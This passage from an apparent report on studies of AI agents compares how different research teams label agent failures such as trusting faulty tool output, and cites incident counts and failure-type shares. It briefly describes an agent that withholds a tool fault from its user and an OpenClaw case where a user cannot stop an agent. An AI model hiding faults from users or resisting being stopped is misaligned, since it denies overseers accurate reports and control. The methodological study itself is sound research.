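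- The Carnegie Mellon team would mark the answer correct. But the agent never repeated the damaged call, so it would also be among the runs that the team reads as having accepted the data.
- By the rules of *When Tools Silently Lie*, the agent made a fresh check, which rules out blind compliance.
- Kraishan's judge would probably record that the agent did not notice the fault, because the agent's next message didn't mention it. A separate measure would record that it changed its plan.
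- The verification rule that Adeniji and colleagues audited counts only a repeat of the same call, so it would record no re-check.

The agent did everything right except tell the user about the fault. This behavior would raise the rate of accepted data in one study and the rate of checking in another, even though both studies would describe their subject as agents' trust in faulty tools.

### What the lack of shared names costs

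The most obvious problem is that readers can't compare published rates. A difference between two studies may come from the agents, from the way each team collected its cases, or from its definitions. A shared codebook can rule out definitions as the explanation, but not the other two. Li and colleagues applied one codebook to both of their collections and still got very different profiles. Failures of outside tools and services made up 26.3% of the cases from software projects and 2.8% of those from research papers. For planning failures, the shares were 0.7% and 8.1%. Developers tend to file a report when a service breaks, and researchers tend to write about reasoning, so neither collection shows how often these failures occur in use.

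Incidents are also difficult to count across databases. Wang and colleagues drew their cases from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and a repository called AIAAIC. Among 36 entries with "agent" in the title, they found only six incidents that appeared in both collections. Many relevant entries don't mention an agent in the title, so the team also searched for 98 products by name. They then checked a random sample of 280 entries that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that share holds for all 2,775 entries passed over, the search missed about 230 incidents, and the 695 in the study are roughly three quarters of the relevant ones.

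The choice of label limits what anyone can count later. A researcher counting how often agents lose an instruction during compaction would miss the OpenClaw case when searching by cause, because its label describes the user's failed attempts to stop the agent. Similarly, a developer looking for remedies for "blind compliance" could easily miss the Carnegie Mellon monitor, which addresses nearly the same problem under another name.

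A single taxonomy would not solve all of this and probably isn't achievable, because people who repair software and people who study its users need different categories. Researchers could more easily publish the facts behind their labels. Adeniji and colleagues recommend that every automatic label come with its evidence, any correction by a person, and notes on whether the question applied to the run and whether a time or step limit cut the run short. For the revenue task, the essential facts would fit in two lines: what the tool returned, and what the agent reported compared with the correct total. Another team could apply its own label to that record without repeating the experiment.
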